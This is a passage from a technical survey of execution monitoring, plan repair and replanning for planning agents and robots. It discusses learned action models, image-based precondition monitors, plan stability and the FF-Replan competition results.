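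Errors in effects are easier to catch because the agent sees the next state. If the model wrongly predicts that opening the vial heats it, the robot finds a cold vial right afterward and has done no harm. A missing effect is harder to catch. Suppose the model omits that pouring empties the vial, and the robot plans to fill two flasks from it. A check of only the listed effects passes after the first pour because the first flask is full. Comparing the whole predicted state with the observed one reveals the empty vial, but it also raises an alarm when a colleague switches on a light. A whole-plan check avoids both problems here. It detects that the vial is empty when the second pour needs it full, and it ignores the light because the light doesn't affect the plan.

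Monitoring remains useful when the model is wrong because observations do not come from the model. The agent can see that the goal is still false at the end of the plan, or that an action changed nothing. A single mismatch proves that the model is wrong if actions are deterministic, the agent sees every fact correctly, and nobody else interferes. Otherwise, a mismatch is only evidence that the model is wrong. A limit on repeated attempts would also end PLANEX's loop, even if the agent did not know what was wrong.

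*EMPIRIC* (2026) gives the example of a robot agent that plans with a learned simulator. If the agent expects two glued blocks to rise together and they separate, the observed positions contradict its model of the glue. Because the agent is uncertain about the state, it samples several possible states and treats an expected fact as absent if it holds in fewer than half of them. It can then revise the plan, gather more information or correct the model.

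A robot cannot tell from observation that an action it has not tried is dangerous. It also cannot identify a cause of failure that it has no way to sense or represent, such as a hairline crack in a glass.

### Learning what to expect from images

A monitor can avoid some of the planner's errors if it gets its expectations from a source other than the planner. In *ConditionNET*, Sliwowski and Lee (2025) trained a neural network to recognise preconditions and effects in camera images. Given an image and an action described in words, such as picking up a bottle, the network classifies the image as satisfying the action's precondition, showing its effect, or neither.

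The network has two stages. The first combines image features from an existing pretrained vision model into a representation of the whole scene. The second also receives the description of the action, so it can focus on the relevant objects and ignore others, such as broccoli on the table. An additional training objective teaches the network to match the difference between the scenes before and after a successful action to the action's description, since the change should show which action took place. Without this objective, accuracy at detecting anomalies fell from 96% to 92% on the combined data.

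Sliwowski and Lee recorded 406 successful and 138 failed demonstrations, in which a person remotely controlled a robot arm that picked up, poured, placed and wiped. They also used an older dataset of 235 demonstrations with a different robot. They trained on 70% of the data and tested on the rest:

| Accuracy | Older dataset | New dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting anomalies, ConditionNET | 89% | 97% |
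| Detecting anomalies, best alternative tested | 82% | 86% |
| Recognising precondition, effect or neither, ConditionNET | 88% | 99% |

On the real robot, a prepared schedule of skills determines what the camera should show. While the arm approaches an object, the image should satisfy the action's precondition, and after the action it should show the effect. The monitor raises an alarm only if a mismatch lasts for eight consecutive images, which filters out some false alarms. The network has about 30 million parameters and evaluates six actions in 21 milliseconds, compared with 14 seconds for ChatGPT-4, so it can process every camera image.

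The monitor is off during the main part of each action because images of a half-finished pour are ambiguous. When a person pulled the robot and caused a spill, the alarm therefore came only after the pouring phase had ended. Before an action, the monitor can respond sooner, for example by stopping the grasp if someone removes the bottle while the arm is approaching.

A monitor like this could catch a precondition that the planner's model lacks, particularly if the failed demonstrations include cases where that precondition is unmet, but there is no guarantee that it will. If the lamp was on in every training image, the network might accept or reject a dark bench, and nobody can tell which without testing. Sliwowski and Lee also found that the monitor generalises poorly to robots not in the training data.

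### Deciding what is worth checking

A check can take time or money, and sensors make mistakes. Boutilier (2000), in *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions*, therefore treats monitoring as a decision problem. At each step the agent chooses which preconditions of the remaining actions to check, and then either continues with the plan or switches to the best alternative. It keeps a probability that each precondition holds and updates it after every sensor report. This makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

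In Boutilier's example, an agent plans to drive from A through B to C, but the road from B to C may be blocked. With a perfect sensor, checking the road at B is worth

Pr(blocked) × (value of the best detour from B − value after driving into the blockage),

and the agent should check if this exceeds the cost. Checking at A may be worth more, because there may be better detours from there. But if the agent will not reach the road for hours, a traffic jam may clear before it arrives.

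The timing can matter a lot, as in one of Boutilier's three-step test problems. Completing the plan is worth 20. If the third action's precondition has failed and the agent tries the action anyway, it ends up with 2. Switching to another plan is worth 12 before the first step but only 4 before the third. Checking the precondition subtracts 0.7 from the agent's total. Suppose the agent believes there is a 20% chance that this precondition has failed, and also believes that the other two hold and that nothing will change in the meantime.

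With a perfect sensor, a check before the first step is worth 0.2 × (12 − 2) = 2, well above its cost. Just before the third step, the same check is worth only 0.2 × (4 − 2) = 0.4, so the agent should skip it.

The sensor in the test problem misses 30% of failures and raises a false alarm 10% of the time when the precondition holds. This reduces the value of the early check to 0.76, barely above its cost. The late check is now worth nothing, because the agent would continue whatever the sensor reported. After an alarm, the probability of failure is about 64%, but continuing is still worth about 8.5 on average, while switching is worth only 4.

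An exact solution is rarely practical because each added precondition doubles the number of states. Solving this three-step problem exactly took 2.7 hours on a computer of the time. Boutilier's approximation, which solves a separate small problem for each precondition and then combines the answers, took about six seconds. The value of its decisions was within 5% of the optimum on average and about 17% below it in the worst case. It took about four hours for a 400-step plan.

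The method needs estimates of how often preconditions fail and how valuable the alternatives are, which a learner may not have. It also assumes the agent knows the preconditions. If the model does not list *open* as a precondition of heating, the agent will never consider checking it.

### Watching for opportunities

Some unexpected changes make a task easier. *Intelligent Execution through Plan Analysis* (Borrajo and Veloso, 2024) describes a monitor that looks for these changes by recording the plan's *causal links*. A causal link connects an action that makes a fact true to a later action or goal that needs that fact. In the vial plan, opening supplies *open* to heating and pouring, heating supplies *hot* to pouring, and pouring supplies *delivered* to the goal. If one of these facts becomes true early, the monitor deletes the links that supply it. An action with no outgoing links left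 has no purpose, so the monitor removes it and any earlier actions that only prepared for it.

In one of their examples, a robot has to collect two objects from different rooms. Its six-step plan is to go to each room, prepare the object there and grasp it. When it reaches the first room, another agent hands it the second object. The monitor removes the second grasp, then the preparation for it, then the trip to the second room, which leaves two steps instead of five. PLANEX would also have skipped the trip, since the goal would have been true once the robot held both objects. But with causal links, the monitor can shorten the plan immediately, and the perception system can determine in advance which facts to look for.

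Borrajo and Veloso compared this method with replanning after every difference between the predicted and observed states. In three simulated domains, their method needed up to a hundred times less computation, while the robot usually executed the same number of actions or slightly more. In one problem with 40 objects, it executed 110 actions instead of 103. The comparison somewhat favors causal links. In the room domain, the robot discovered five new objects after every action, and the competing method replanned each time. An ordinary check of the whole plan would have ignored those objects, as the causal-link method did.

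Fritz and McIlraith ask the stricter question of whether the current plan is still the best one. They store the alternatives the planner considered and the conditions that determine their costs. When something changes, the monitor re-evaluates only what the change affects. In their experiments, this was on average about a hundred times faster than replanning.

Removing steps is riskier when the model is learned. Suppose the heater also stirs the sample, but the model doesn't include this effect. The omission does no harm as long as the robot heats every vial. If a vial arrives already hot, the monitor removes the heating step and the robot pours an unstirred sample.

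## Repairing the plan or planning again

When no remaining part of the plan leads from the observed state to the goal, the agent has to repair the plan or replan. Van der Krogt and de Weerdt (2005), in *Plan Repair as an Extension of Planning*, give the example of someone who plans to drive to a meeting and then finds that the car has a flat tyre. The driver can keep the plan by adding a few actions to change the tyre. If there is no time for that, the driver has to remove the drive from the plan and take a taxi instead.

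### Removing actions, then adding them

Some repair systems only add actions. O-Plan, a 1990s system, stops when an action fails to produce an effect that a later action needs. It then inserts a prepared repair, such as a tyre change, and resumes the old plan. It cannot recover if nobody has prepared a repair for the failure, and it never drops an old action that has become an obstacle.

Van der Krogt and de Weerdt split repair into removing actions that obstruct the goal and adding actions that lead to it. An ordinary planner can add the actions. To choose which actions to remove, the algorithm uses a heuristic that many planners already have, which estimates how much work a partial plan still needs.

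Suppose the laboratory robot has to deliver a red sample to one flask and a blue sample to another. Its plan is to open, heat and pour the red vial, then do the same with the blue one. Before it starts, a colleague empties the red vial, but a full replacement is on the rack. The plan's causal links connect the red actions to each other and the blue actions to each other, but none connects a red action to a blue one.

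The algorithm first tries removing single actions at the edges of the plan, meaning those that rely on the current state or produce a goal. If that is not enough, it extends each removal to the neighbouring linked actions and merges any groups that overlap. In this example, the merged groups are the three red actions and the three blue ones:

| Removed | Left in the plan | Can a planner complete it by adding actions? |
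|---|---|---|
| nothing | all six actions | no, because nothing refills the red vial |
| any single action | at least two actions that need a full red vial | no |
| the three blue actions | the three red actions | no |
| the three red actions | a working plan for the blue sample | yes, with three new actions |

The planner completes the last option by adding actions to open, heat and pour the replacement vial. The repaired plan has six actions, three of them from the old plan. If no removal had worked, the algorithm would have tried removing larger groups of actions until it removed the whole plan and replanned from scratch.

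Repaired plans tend to be slightly longer than new ones, because the heuristic measures how much the planner still has to add, not the length of the whole plan. In one of van der Krogt and de Weerdt's examples, a robot plans to take a ball from room A to room B, but then the goal changes to room C. Keeping the old plan requires three more actions (pick up the ball in B, move to C and drop it), while removing the trip to B requires four new ones. The algorithm therefore keeps the trip, and the robot uses six actions instead of four.

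### Whether repair saves time

Nebel and Koehler (1995), in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, compared the worst cases of repairing a plan and planning again under several assumptions. They found that reusing a plan has no provable advantage in efficiency, even though part of the work is already done.

Repairing a plan can be as hard as planning from scratch, even when only one fact has changed. For example, we can take any hard planning problem and add a button that achieves the goal immediately, provided that a certain fuse is intact. The plan is then a single step, pressing the button. If the fuse blows and the agent cannot replace it, that plan is useless and the agent faces the original hard problem.

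The result is stronger for *conservative* repair, which reuses as much of the old plan as possible. *Plan Modification versus Plan Generation* (Nebel and Koehler, 1993) shows that this kind of repair can be strictly harder than planning from scratch. A planner can stop at any plan that works, but a conservative repair algorithm also has to make sure that no other working plan would keep more of the old one.

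These results concern worst cases, and the second applies only to algorithms that must keep as much of the original plan as possible. The algorithm of van der Krogt and de Weerdt is not one of these, since it accepts the first removal that leads to a working plan. In the worst case, it spends time on failed repairs and then has to replan anyway.

Van der Krogt and de Weerdt added their repair method to an existing planner, VHPOP, and tested it on more than 250 problems from three domains, in which they changed a few facts or goals after the planner had made a plan. In practice, repair was faster than replanning in all but a few cases, and it solved some problems on which replanning ran out of time or memory. This is probably because the planner usually had a much smaller problem to solve after the removals. But the retained actions sometimes sent the search in the wrong direction. In one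 logistics problem, the planner backtracked 228 times during repair, compared with 45 times when it planned from scratch.

The choice of which actions to remove also affects how long repair takes. GPG, another repair system, keeps the beginning and end of a plan and replaces the inconsistent middle, removing more of the plan if it cannot connect the two. On average, it took two to four times as long as van der Krogt and de Weerdt's method in the gripper and logistics domains, but half as long in a domain with rockets. In some of the logistics problems, the only change was additional packages to deliver. Van der Krogt and de Weerdt's method could keep the whole plan in those cases, while GPG removed quite a few actions before extending it.

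Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (*Plan stability*, 2006) built repair into another planner, LPG, and found that it could also produce plans more efficiently than replanning, but they tested only changes that occur before execution starts. Goldman, Kuter and Freedman (*Stable Plan Repair for State-Space HTN Planning*, 2020) extended LPG to handle disturbances in the middle of a plan. They compared repair with replanning on 70 problems from three domains, with ten random disturbances for each problem. Repair was clearly faster in Openstacks, a domain about filling orders. In the other two domains, LPG needed only a few hundredths of a second with either method, so repair could save little time.

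Goldman and colleagues also tested their own repair method, SHOPFixer. It works with a *hierarchical* planner, which breaks large tasks into smaller ones until it reaches actions. When a disturbance makes a step impossible, SHOPFixer goes back to the task that step belonged to and plans again from there. It was substantially faster than replanning in all three domains. SHOPFixer requires the planner to record causal links while making the original plan, but this added little to the planning time.

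None of these experiments measures how often recovery is possible. Goldman and colleagues designed their disturbances so that every problem stayed solvable. Neither method could recover from a burst vial if there were no replacement.

### When others depend on the plan

Saving time is only one reason to keep an old plan. Other people may have made bookings or promises that depend on it, as van der Krogt and de Weerdt point out. Users may also be confused when a trivial disturbance leads to a completely different plan.

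Fox and colleagues call the similarity between the old plan and the new one *plan stability*. They measure it by counting the actions that appear in only one of the two plans. For an old plan π and a new plan π′, the distance is

*D*(π, π′) = |π \ π′| + |π′ \ π|,

and a smaller distance means a more stable plan. In the example with two samples, the repaired plan loses three actions and gains three, so the distance is 6. Now suppose that the rack also holds a spare blue vial, which a colleague has reserved for another experiment. If the model does not include the reservation, a planner that starts from scratch has no reason to prefer the old blue vial to the spare. A plan that uses both spares has a distance of 12, and it also ruins the colleague's experiment.

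In the experiments of Fox and colleagues, repair produced more stable plans than replanning. Goldman and colleagues confirmed this for both planners they tested, including in the domains where repair with LPG saved no time. They used a different measure of stability because counting actions ignores their order and how similar they are. Under that count, delivering the blue sample before the red one would not change the distance, and switching from one truck to another is as large a change as switching from a truck to a boat. Their measure compresses the text of both plans together and treats the plans as similar if this takes little more space than compressing one of them.

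Cushing and Kambhampati (ICAPS *Poster Session*, 2005) object that similarity to the original plan is only a crude stand-in for what other people need. In their example, Romeo plans to attend a conference in Los Angeles, which is then cancelled. A stable repair would keep the journey, which makes sense only if he has promised to meet his friend Bob there.

Keeping a repaired plan similar to the original can even make it harder to keep a promise. In another version of the story, Romeo forgets his comfortable shoes and is willing to walk only 500 metres to any one destination. He has agreed to meet Bob at a museum, but none of the sights on his walking tour is that close to it. He can keep the appointment only by changing his route, so with a repair that preserves as much of the route as possible, he would often miss it.

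Cushing and Kambhampati propose adding each promise to the planning problem as a goal with a reward. The planner can then break a promise when the reward doesn't justify keeping it. This seems better than maximising similarity to the old plan when the agent knows what it has promised. But if people have relied on the old plan without telling the agent, the agent has no promises to add, and staying close to that plan is a reasonable precaution.

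### Retrying and replanning on robots

*Reactive Long Horizon Task Execution via Visual Skill and Precondition Models* (Mukherjee, Paxton and colleagues, 2020) measured how much recovery helps a robot arm stack four blocks in a given order. Neural networks trained in simulation controlled some of the arm's movements and estimated from camera data whether statements such as "the red block is on the green block" were true. The planner used these estimates and a predefined list of each action's preconditions and effects.

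Before each action, the robot checks the preconditions. If they do not hold, it goes back through the plan until it finds an action whose preconditions do hold, and it continues from there. If it finds none, or has already tried an action five times, it makes a new plan, up to a limit of five plans. The experiments compared this system with one that could only retry and one that could do neither:

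| Successful runs | No recovery | Retries only | Retries and replanning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking, simulation | 229 of 250 | 239 of 250 | 245 of 250 |
| Reordering a stack, simulation | 210 of 250 | 223 of 250 | 240 of 250 |
| Stacking, real robot | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

In the simulated stacking task, retries accounted for ten of the sixteen additional successes. If the arm drops a block nearby, it may only need to pick the block up again. The robot has to replan when recovery requires an action that is not in the old plan. For instance, if the tower topples and a block lands outside the arm's normal working area, the robot first has to pull the block back. Recovery also helped more in reordering, where the plans are longer and an uncorrected error is more likely.

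The gain on the real robot is striking, but ten runs is a small sample. Most failures there occurred because the tower fell and some blocks ended up too far away for the robot to pull back. Most mistakes in this domain were reversible, but the irreversible ones limited what recovery could achieve.

The study provides less evidence about wrong action models, because the list of preconditions and effects was predefined and the reported failures came mainly from imprecise movements, falling towers and blocked camera views.

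A more recent robot system reuses as much of its plan as it can. Yuan and Holladay (2026), in *I Won't Know Until I Try*, consider tasks in which the robot has to test something by touch, such as whether a mug can be moved, a pen has ink or a drawer is locked. The system first assumes that every test will turn out well and makes a complete plan. During execution, it repeats the following steps:

1. It simulates the remaining plan from the observed state and removes any actions that would no longer work.
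2. It checks whether the robot can execute the next retained action immediately.
3. If not, it searches for a short sequence of actions that would make the next action possible. If this search fails, it tries the same for each later retained action in turn.
4. If it cannot reconnect to any retained action, it discards the plan and starts again.

Yuan and Holladay ran this system and a replanning baseline 160 times each in simulation. The system completed 152 tasks and the baseline 145. Among tasks that both completed, the system was faster on average in seven of eight settings. In the hardest setting with containers, planning during execution took the system 22 seconds on average, compared with 237 for the baseline, and the whole task took 128 seconds, compared with 367. The system discarded its plan only 14 times in its 152 successful runs.

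As in the experiments of Borrajo and Veloso, the baseline replanned after every mismatch, which probably exaggerates the system's advantage. The system also executed more actions in some settings, such as 34 instead of 30 when sorting five objects by whether they could be moved. Reuse saved a lot of time here because the planner also has to compute grasps and collision-free movements, which makes each new plan slow to produce.

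### How a wrong model defeats both methods

Repair and replanning both rely on the action model, so its errors affect both, just as they affect a monitor. Repair may keep an action that will fail or remove one that would have succeeded, and replanning may make the same mistakes in a new plan.

Even so, a new plan can sometimes get around an error in the model. Using the model in which opening the vial also heats it, the robot plans open–pour, but finds the vial cold after opening it. When it replans from {open, full}, it cannot use the false effect again, because opening requires a sealed vial. The planner returns heat–pour, and the robot delivers the sample even though its model is still wrong.

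Recovery is harder if the failed action leaves the state unchanged, as in version one of the vial example. PLANEX could loop there by repeating the failed command, and calling the planner does not help if the learned model lacks the precondition *open* for heating:

1. The state is {sealed, full}, and the planner returns heat–open–pour.
2. The robot sends the command to heat, but the interlock keeps the heater off.
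3. The effect check finds a cold vial, so the robot calls the planner again. The state is still {sealed, full}.
4. The planner receives the same model, state and goal as before. If it is deterministic, it returns heat–open–pour again, and the robot goes back to the second step.

Repair does not break this loop. According to the model, the old plan still works from the current state, so the repair algorithm has nothing to remove. If the robot has already crossed heating off the plan, the algorithm will add it again because pouring needs a hot vial. The model allows heating and opening in either order, so the algorithm may put the new heating step first.

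A planner that breaks ties at random would eventually return open–heat–pour, since the faulty model allows that plan too. The robot could also escape by checking only preconditions. It would not notice that heating had failed and would open the vial. It would then stop before pouring because the vial was cold, replan from {open, full}, and get the working plan heat–pour. Both escapes depend on the model allowing a correct plan. If the model omits that heating makes the vial hot, for example, the planner will find no plan from {sealed, full} or from {open, full}.

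Cushing and Kambhampati illustrate the same loop with a car that will not start. Romeo is still at home and wants to reach Los Angeles, so the plan to drive there looks as good as before. They argue that many systems allow this loop because the systems represent a failure only as a change in the state or the goal. That representation works if failures are unrelated to the agent's actions, as when a colleague empties a vial. Otherwise the agent must also change its model of the action, for instance by recording that trying to drive this car has no effect.

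Yuan and Holladay's system avoids one form of the loop by adding a fact to the state. Its model optimistically predicts that pushing a mug will show that it is movable. If the mug doesn't move, the physical state barely changes, and a planner with this model could keep proposing the same push. The system therefore records that it has checked the mug, and the model allows a push only on unchecked objects. This prevents repeated tests, but a person had to anticipate the problem and write the rule for each kind of test.

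The same failure can recur even when the state changes. Suppose version two of the example has three spare vials on the rack. After the first vial bursts, the robot replans with the next one, and the planner may again put heating before opening. Each burst leaves one fewer vial, but the model still lacks the precondition. A deterministic planner that makes the same choice each time will destroy all four vials before it reports that no plan exists.

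## Planning as if outcomes were certain, then replanning

Much of the evidence for replanning comes from planners that deliberately simplify a correct model. The model gives the probabilities of each action's possible outcomes, but the planners treat outcomes as certain so they can plan quickly, and they replan if something else happens.

Some planners treat outcomes as certain to save computation, since a classical planner only has to find one path to the goal. When outcomes depend on chance, a single sequence of actions may not be enough. A full solution is a *policy*, which gives the agent an action for every state it might reach. Trevizan and Veloso point out in *Short-Sighted Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* that the number of such states can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. With only 30 yes-or-no facts, there can be about a billion states.

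### How FF-Replan works

The best-known planner of this kind is the one that Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007), in *FF-Replan*, describe. It starts from a model that lists the possible outcomes of each action and their probabilities, and it works as follows:

1. Before the first action, it turns the model into a classical one in which every action has a single certain outcome. This step is the *determinization*.
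2. It calls FF, a fast classical planner, to find a plan from the current state.
3. It simulates this plan in the simplified model and stores each predicted state in a table, together with the action planned for that state.
4. It executes the action stored for the current state and observes the result.
5. If the table contains the new state, it returns to step 4. Otherwise it returns to step 2.

The process ends when the agent reaches the goal or FF finds no plan.

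Yoon and colleagues tried two determinizations. The first keeps one outcome of each action, usually the likeliest, and drops the rest. The second, the *all-outcomes* determinization, turns every outcome into a separate action. Suppose the laboratory robot heats an open vial on a burner that sometimes fails to light and sometimes cracks the glass:

| Outcome of heating | Probability | Likeliest outcome only | All outcomes |
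|---|---|---|---|
| the vial gets hot | 60% | *heat* always does this | *heat-A* always does this |
| nothing happens | 30% | left out | *heat-B* always does this |
| the vial cracks | 10% | left out | *heat-C* always does this |

Both versions produce the plan open, heat, pour, with *heat-A* as the second step in the all-outcomes version. During execution, FF-Replan translates *heat-A* back into the real action. If nothing happens, the robot's state is already in the table, so it heats again. If the vial cracks and there is no spare, no plan exists. The robot therefore delivers the sample with probability 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or about 86%.

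The most-likely-outcome model omits the crack. The all-outcomes model includes it as *heat-C*, but FF normally leaves that action out of its plans because it doesn't help reach the goal. This model also treats the three outcomes as separate actions the robot can choose between, although the robot cannot choose which outcome it gets. If the laboratory also has a water bath that takes one more step but never cracks the glass, FF will normally still plan to use the burner with either model because that plan is shorter.

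The two versions behave differently when the useful outcome is unlikely. Suppose the burner wears out and heats the vial only 30% of the time and does nothing 60% of the time. In the model that keeps only each action's most likely outcome, heating now has no effect, so FF finds no plan. In the all-outcomes model, FF still plans with *heat-A*, and the robot keeps trying until the vial is hot or broken, which gives it a 75% chance of success. In general, the all-outcomes version takes an action only if it begins some plan with a non-zero chance of reaching the goal.

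But that chance can be tiny. *Probabilistic Planning with Reduced Models* (Pineda and Zilberstein, 2019) shows this with a simulated racing car that must reach the finish line in as few moves as possible. The car sometimes accelerates in a direction the driver did not intend, even when the driver chooses to coast. An all-outcomes planner can therefore plan to coast the whole way and rely on a series of unlikely errors to steer the car around the track. On three tracks, the all-outcomes version took 103% to 127% more moves than the optimal policy, while the best single-outcome version took 9% to 49% more.

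### The competition results

FF-Replan became well known by winning the first probabilistic track of the International Planning Competition in 2004. Younes, Littman and colleagues (2005) describe the competition in *The First Probabilistic Track of the International Planning Competition*. Planners received the complete model of each problem, including all probabilities. They sent actions to a server, which drew the outcomes at random and returned the next state. Each planner had 15 minutes to make 30 attempts at a problem.

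The official entry, and winner, was the likeliest-outcome version. Yoon and colleagues later ran the all-outcomes version on the same twenty problems. The table shows successful attempts out of 30, with the number that the best possible strategy would achieve on average:

| Problems | Dead ends | Likeliest outcome | All outcomes | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (nine problems) | no | 30 on seven, 0 on two | 30 on each | 30 |
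| Boxworld (five problems) | no | 30 on each | 30 on each | 30 |
| Filing documents | no | 14 | 29 | 30 |
| Air travel | no | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Driving, with roadside help | no | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Driving, without help (the tire problem) | yes | 7 | 7 | about 17 |
| Towers of Hanoi | yes | 0 | 11 | about 19 |
| Exploding blocks | yes | 3 | 5 | about 15 |

In blocksworld, a block slips and falls onto the table a quarter of the time. In Boxworld, a delivery truck ends up in the wrong city a fifth of the time. These accidents only delay the agent, since it can pick the block up again or drive on from the wrong city. Younes and colleagues attribute FF-Replan's victory mainly to the large share of such problems in the competition. On the other six problems, it did worse than most of its competitors.

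The air travel problem is a real example of the worn burner problem. Boarding a passenger succeeds only one time in twenty and otherwise changes nothing, so boarding never succeeds in a model that keeps only the most likely outcome. The version that includes all outcomes only had to repeat the boarding action until it worked.

In the tire problem, each drive between two places causes a flat tyre 15% of the time, and a car without a spare is then stuck. The shortest route takes nine drives, so the chance of completing it is 0.85⁹, or about 23%. Both versions of FF-Replan succeeded in 7 of 30 attempts, which is also 23%. A longer route that passes several spare tyres would give the car a 57% chance. FF plans as if the tyre never goes flat, so it does not plan to collect a spare.

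In the version with roadside help, the same plan always reaches the goal, but calling for help carries a large penalty, so the plan's optimism lowers the score instead of leading to a dead end. Younes and colleagues calculate an average score of −29 for a planner that takes the shortest route and calls for help when needed. The best strategy collects spares, gives up if it gets stranded, and scores almost 45.

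In the exploding-blocks problem, a block that has not yet exploded has a 30% chance of exploding each time the robot puts it down, which destroys whatever is underneath. Once a block has exploded, it is safe. The standard way to rebuild a tower begins by unstacking every block onto the table, but the table has only an 8% chance of surviving seven blocks. A careful planner first sets off each block by repeatedly putting it down on one it doesn't need. Even so, no competitor that reasoned about the probabilities succeeded in any attempt, so FF-Replan's three and five successes were the best results.

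FF-Replan was not an official entry in 2006, but Yoon and colleagues tested both versions on that year's nine domains as well. The official winner was a planner called FPG. These are the shares of successful attempts:

| Domain | Dead ends | All outcomes | Likeliest outcome | FPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeno World | no | 100% | 7% | 27% |
| Random | no | 100% | 73% | 65% |
| Elevators | no | 93% | 93% | 76% |
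| Blocksworld | no | 86% | 77% | 63% |
| Tireworld | yes | 82% | 69% | 75% |
| Drive | yes | 71% | 0% | 56% |
| Pitchcatch | yes | 54% | 0% | 23% |
| Exploding blocksworld | yes | 52% | 52% | 43% |
| Schedule | yes | 51% | 0% | 54% |

Averaged over the domains, the all-outcomes version of FF-Replan succeeded in 95% of attempts where there were no dead ends and 62% where there were, compared with 58% and 50% for FPG. Dead ends reduced FF-Replan's lead from 37 percentage points to 12. In exploding blocksworld, FF-Replan succeeded in 51.56% of attempts and FPG in 42.67%, which is surprising because FF-Replan had almost always failed in the 2004 version.

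Yoon and colleagues think the unexpected successes came mainly from speed, because planners that reasoned about probabilities could not cope with the larger problems. The problems were also easier than they looked. In the 2006 version of exploding blocksworld, destroying the table did not immediately make the goal unreachable, and a planner could ignore explosions at much less risk. Many of the Tireworld problems did not require a careful choice of route, and in those that did, FF-Replan seems to have avoided flat tyres by luck.

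The all-outcomes version also solved two large blocksworld problems in 2004 on which the likeliest-outcome version failed, apparently because FF took too long. The all-outcomes model has more actions, so one would expect planning to be slower. Yoon and colleagues' best explanation is that the model includes accidental outcomes that can be useful. To move a block to the table, a robot normally has to pick it up and then put it down. In the all-outcomes model, FF can plan to do this in one step, by dropping the block.

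Planning as if outcomes were certain can make planning faster but execution slower. In the 2006 blocksworld problems, FF-Replan needed 73 actions on average in its successful attempts. Another planner, FOALP, succeeded in every attempt and needed 37 on average.

These results show that replanning with a simplified model could beat the other planners of its time, but not that it came close to the best possible behaviour. It clearly fell far short of that in the three 2004 problems with dead ends.

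### Making the planner less optimistic

Later planners kept the fast classical search but restored some of the information that FF-Replan discards. Yoon and colleagues built a simple prototype that, before each step, simulates every available action several times, runs FF-Replan from each resulting state, and compares the average results. Although this is only a one-step lookahead, it significantly improved the results on exploding blocksworld.

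Yoon, Fern and colleagues (2008), in *Probabilistic Planning via Determinization in Hindsight*, went further with FF-Hindsight, a planner that randomly samples possible futures. In each future, it fixes in advance how every action will turn out at every time step, according to the real probabilities. It then uses FF to plan in each future and chooses the action with the lowest average cost. In the vial example, the burner cracks the vial 10% of the time, and FF finds no plan from a cracked vial in any future. If the cost assigned to failure is high enough, the robot will use the water bath.

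FF can no longer choose the outcomes, but it still plans as if it could foresee them. If *F* is a future, π a policy and *C* the resulting cost, the true value of a state *s* and the hindsight estimate are

*V*\*(*s*) = min over π of E_F[*C*(*s*, *F*, π)]

*V*_hind(*s*) = E_F[min over π of *C*(*s*, *F*, π)].

The first line uses a single policy, which has to do well on average over all futures. The second uses the best policy for each future, so with exact planning the estimate can be too low but never too high.

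FF-Hindsight outperformed FF-Replan on many problems, including some that other researchers had designed to defeat planners of this type. But it is slow, because the number of calls to FF grows with the number of available actions and the number of sampled futures.

In *Improving Determinization in Hindsight for Online Probabilistic Planning* (2010), Yoon, Ruml and colleagues made the method faster by evaluating only actions that begin a plan in at least one sampled future. They warn that this can eliminate the best action. Suppose the robot has ten burners, each equally likely to heat the vial or destroy it, and a water bath that always works but takes one step longer. At least one burner works in 1,023 of 1,024 futures, so the shortest plan almost always starts with a burner, and the planner may never evaluate the water bath.

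Sampling can also miss rare outcomes. If an open vial cracks one time in fifty, there is a 55% chance that none of 30 sampled futures includes a crack at the moment when the robot plans to heat it. The 2010 version adds a plan from the all-outcomes model to the sample, which helps when the goal depends on a rare success, as in the air travel problem. This plan does not help with rare accidents, because FF can avoid them in that model by choosing a better outcome.

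Teichteil-Königsbuch, Infantes and Kuter developed RFF, which prepares for deviations before execution. As Trevizan and Veloso describe it, RFF first makes a plan from the most likely outcomes, then adds plans for other states the agent might reach. It stops when the chance of having to replan falls below a chosen limit.

Suppose the robot has one spare vial, uses the original burner, and sets the limit at 5%. The first plan already covers the case where nothing happens, since the robot can heat the vial again. It does not cover a crack, which eventually occurs with probability 0.1 / 0.7, or about 14%, so RFF adds a plan for the spare vial. The robot would then have to replan only if both vials cracked. The probability of that is about 2%, which is below the limit, so RFF stops. Without a spare, RFF would have no plan to add.

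RFF won the 2008 competition, in which many of the other planners also relied on a classical planner.

Pineda and Zilberstein keep some of the uncertainty in the model. They divide each action's outcomes into *primary* outcomes and *exceptions*. The planner accounts for any number of primary outcomes, but at most *k* exceptions in one run. It adds a counter to the state that starts at *k* and drops by one with each exception. While the counter is above zero, the planner uses all outcomes and their real probabilities. At zero, it assumes that only primary outcomes can occur. The version of FF-Replan that uses each action's most likely outcome is the special case with one primary outcome per action and *k* = 0.

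On a racetrack with about 35,000 states and three alternative finish lines, the car's average cost was 19% to 35% above the optimum when no exceptions were allowed (*k* = 0). Allowing one exception (*k* = 1) brought the cost within 4% of the optimum, and planning was still 50 to 300 times faster than with the full model. With *k* = 3, the cost was within 1% of the optimum, but for one of the finish lines planning took longer than with the full model.

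The choice of primary outcome can matter even more. In a version of Tireworld with a triangular road map, Pineda and Zilberstein compared planning as if a tyre never went flat with planning as if it always did. When the planner assumed no flats, it succeeded in 30, 10 and 4 of 50 attempts on the three smallest problems and in none on the other seven. When it assumed a flat every time, it succeeded in all 50 attempts on each of the nine smaller problems and in 28 on the largest, where it ran out of time.

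Pessimism is not a good general rule, though, and Pineda and Zilberstein note that it would do badly on the racetrack. In the vial example, the robot uses the water bath if its model assumes the burner always cracks the glass. Without a water bath, the robot has no plan, much as when a safe action model leads to a refusal. Pineda and Zilberstein instead try every possible determinization on a small problem and use the best one on larger problems in the same domain.

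Trevizan and Veloso limit how far the planner looks ahead instead of which outcomes it considers. Their planner considers everything that can happen within *t* actions and roughly estimates the cost beyond that point. In 81.7% of their test problems, it did at least as well as the best of the earlier competition winners.

By 2025 and 2026, plain FF-Replan was mainly a baseline, but researchers still used its optimistic strategy. For example, Yuan and Holladay's robot system plans with a determinization in which every test by touch turns out well. As in 2004, this strategy is attractive because planning for every combination of outcomes would take much longer.

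### Deliberate simplification and unknown errors

All these planners start with a correct list of each action's possible outcomes and ignore some of them to save time. Pineda and Zilberstein distinguish this from planning with a model that is incomplete because information is missing. An agent with a learned model has this second problem, and it does not know which parts of the model are wrong.

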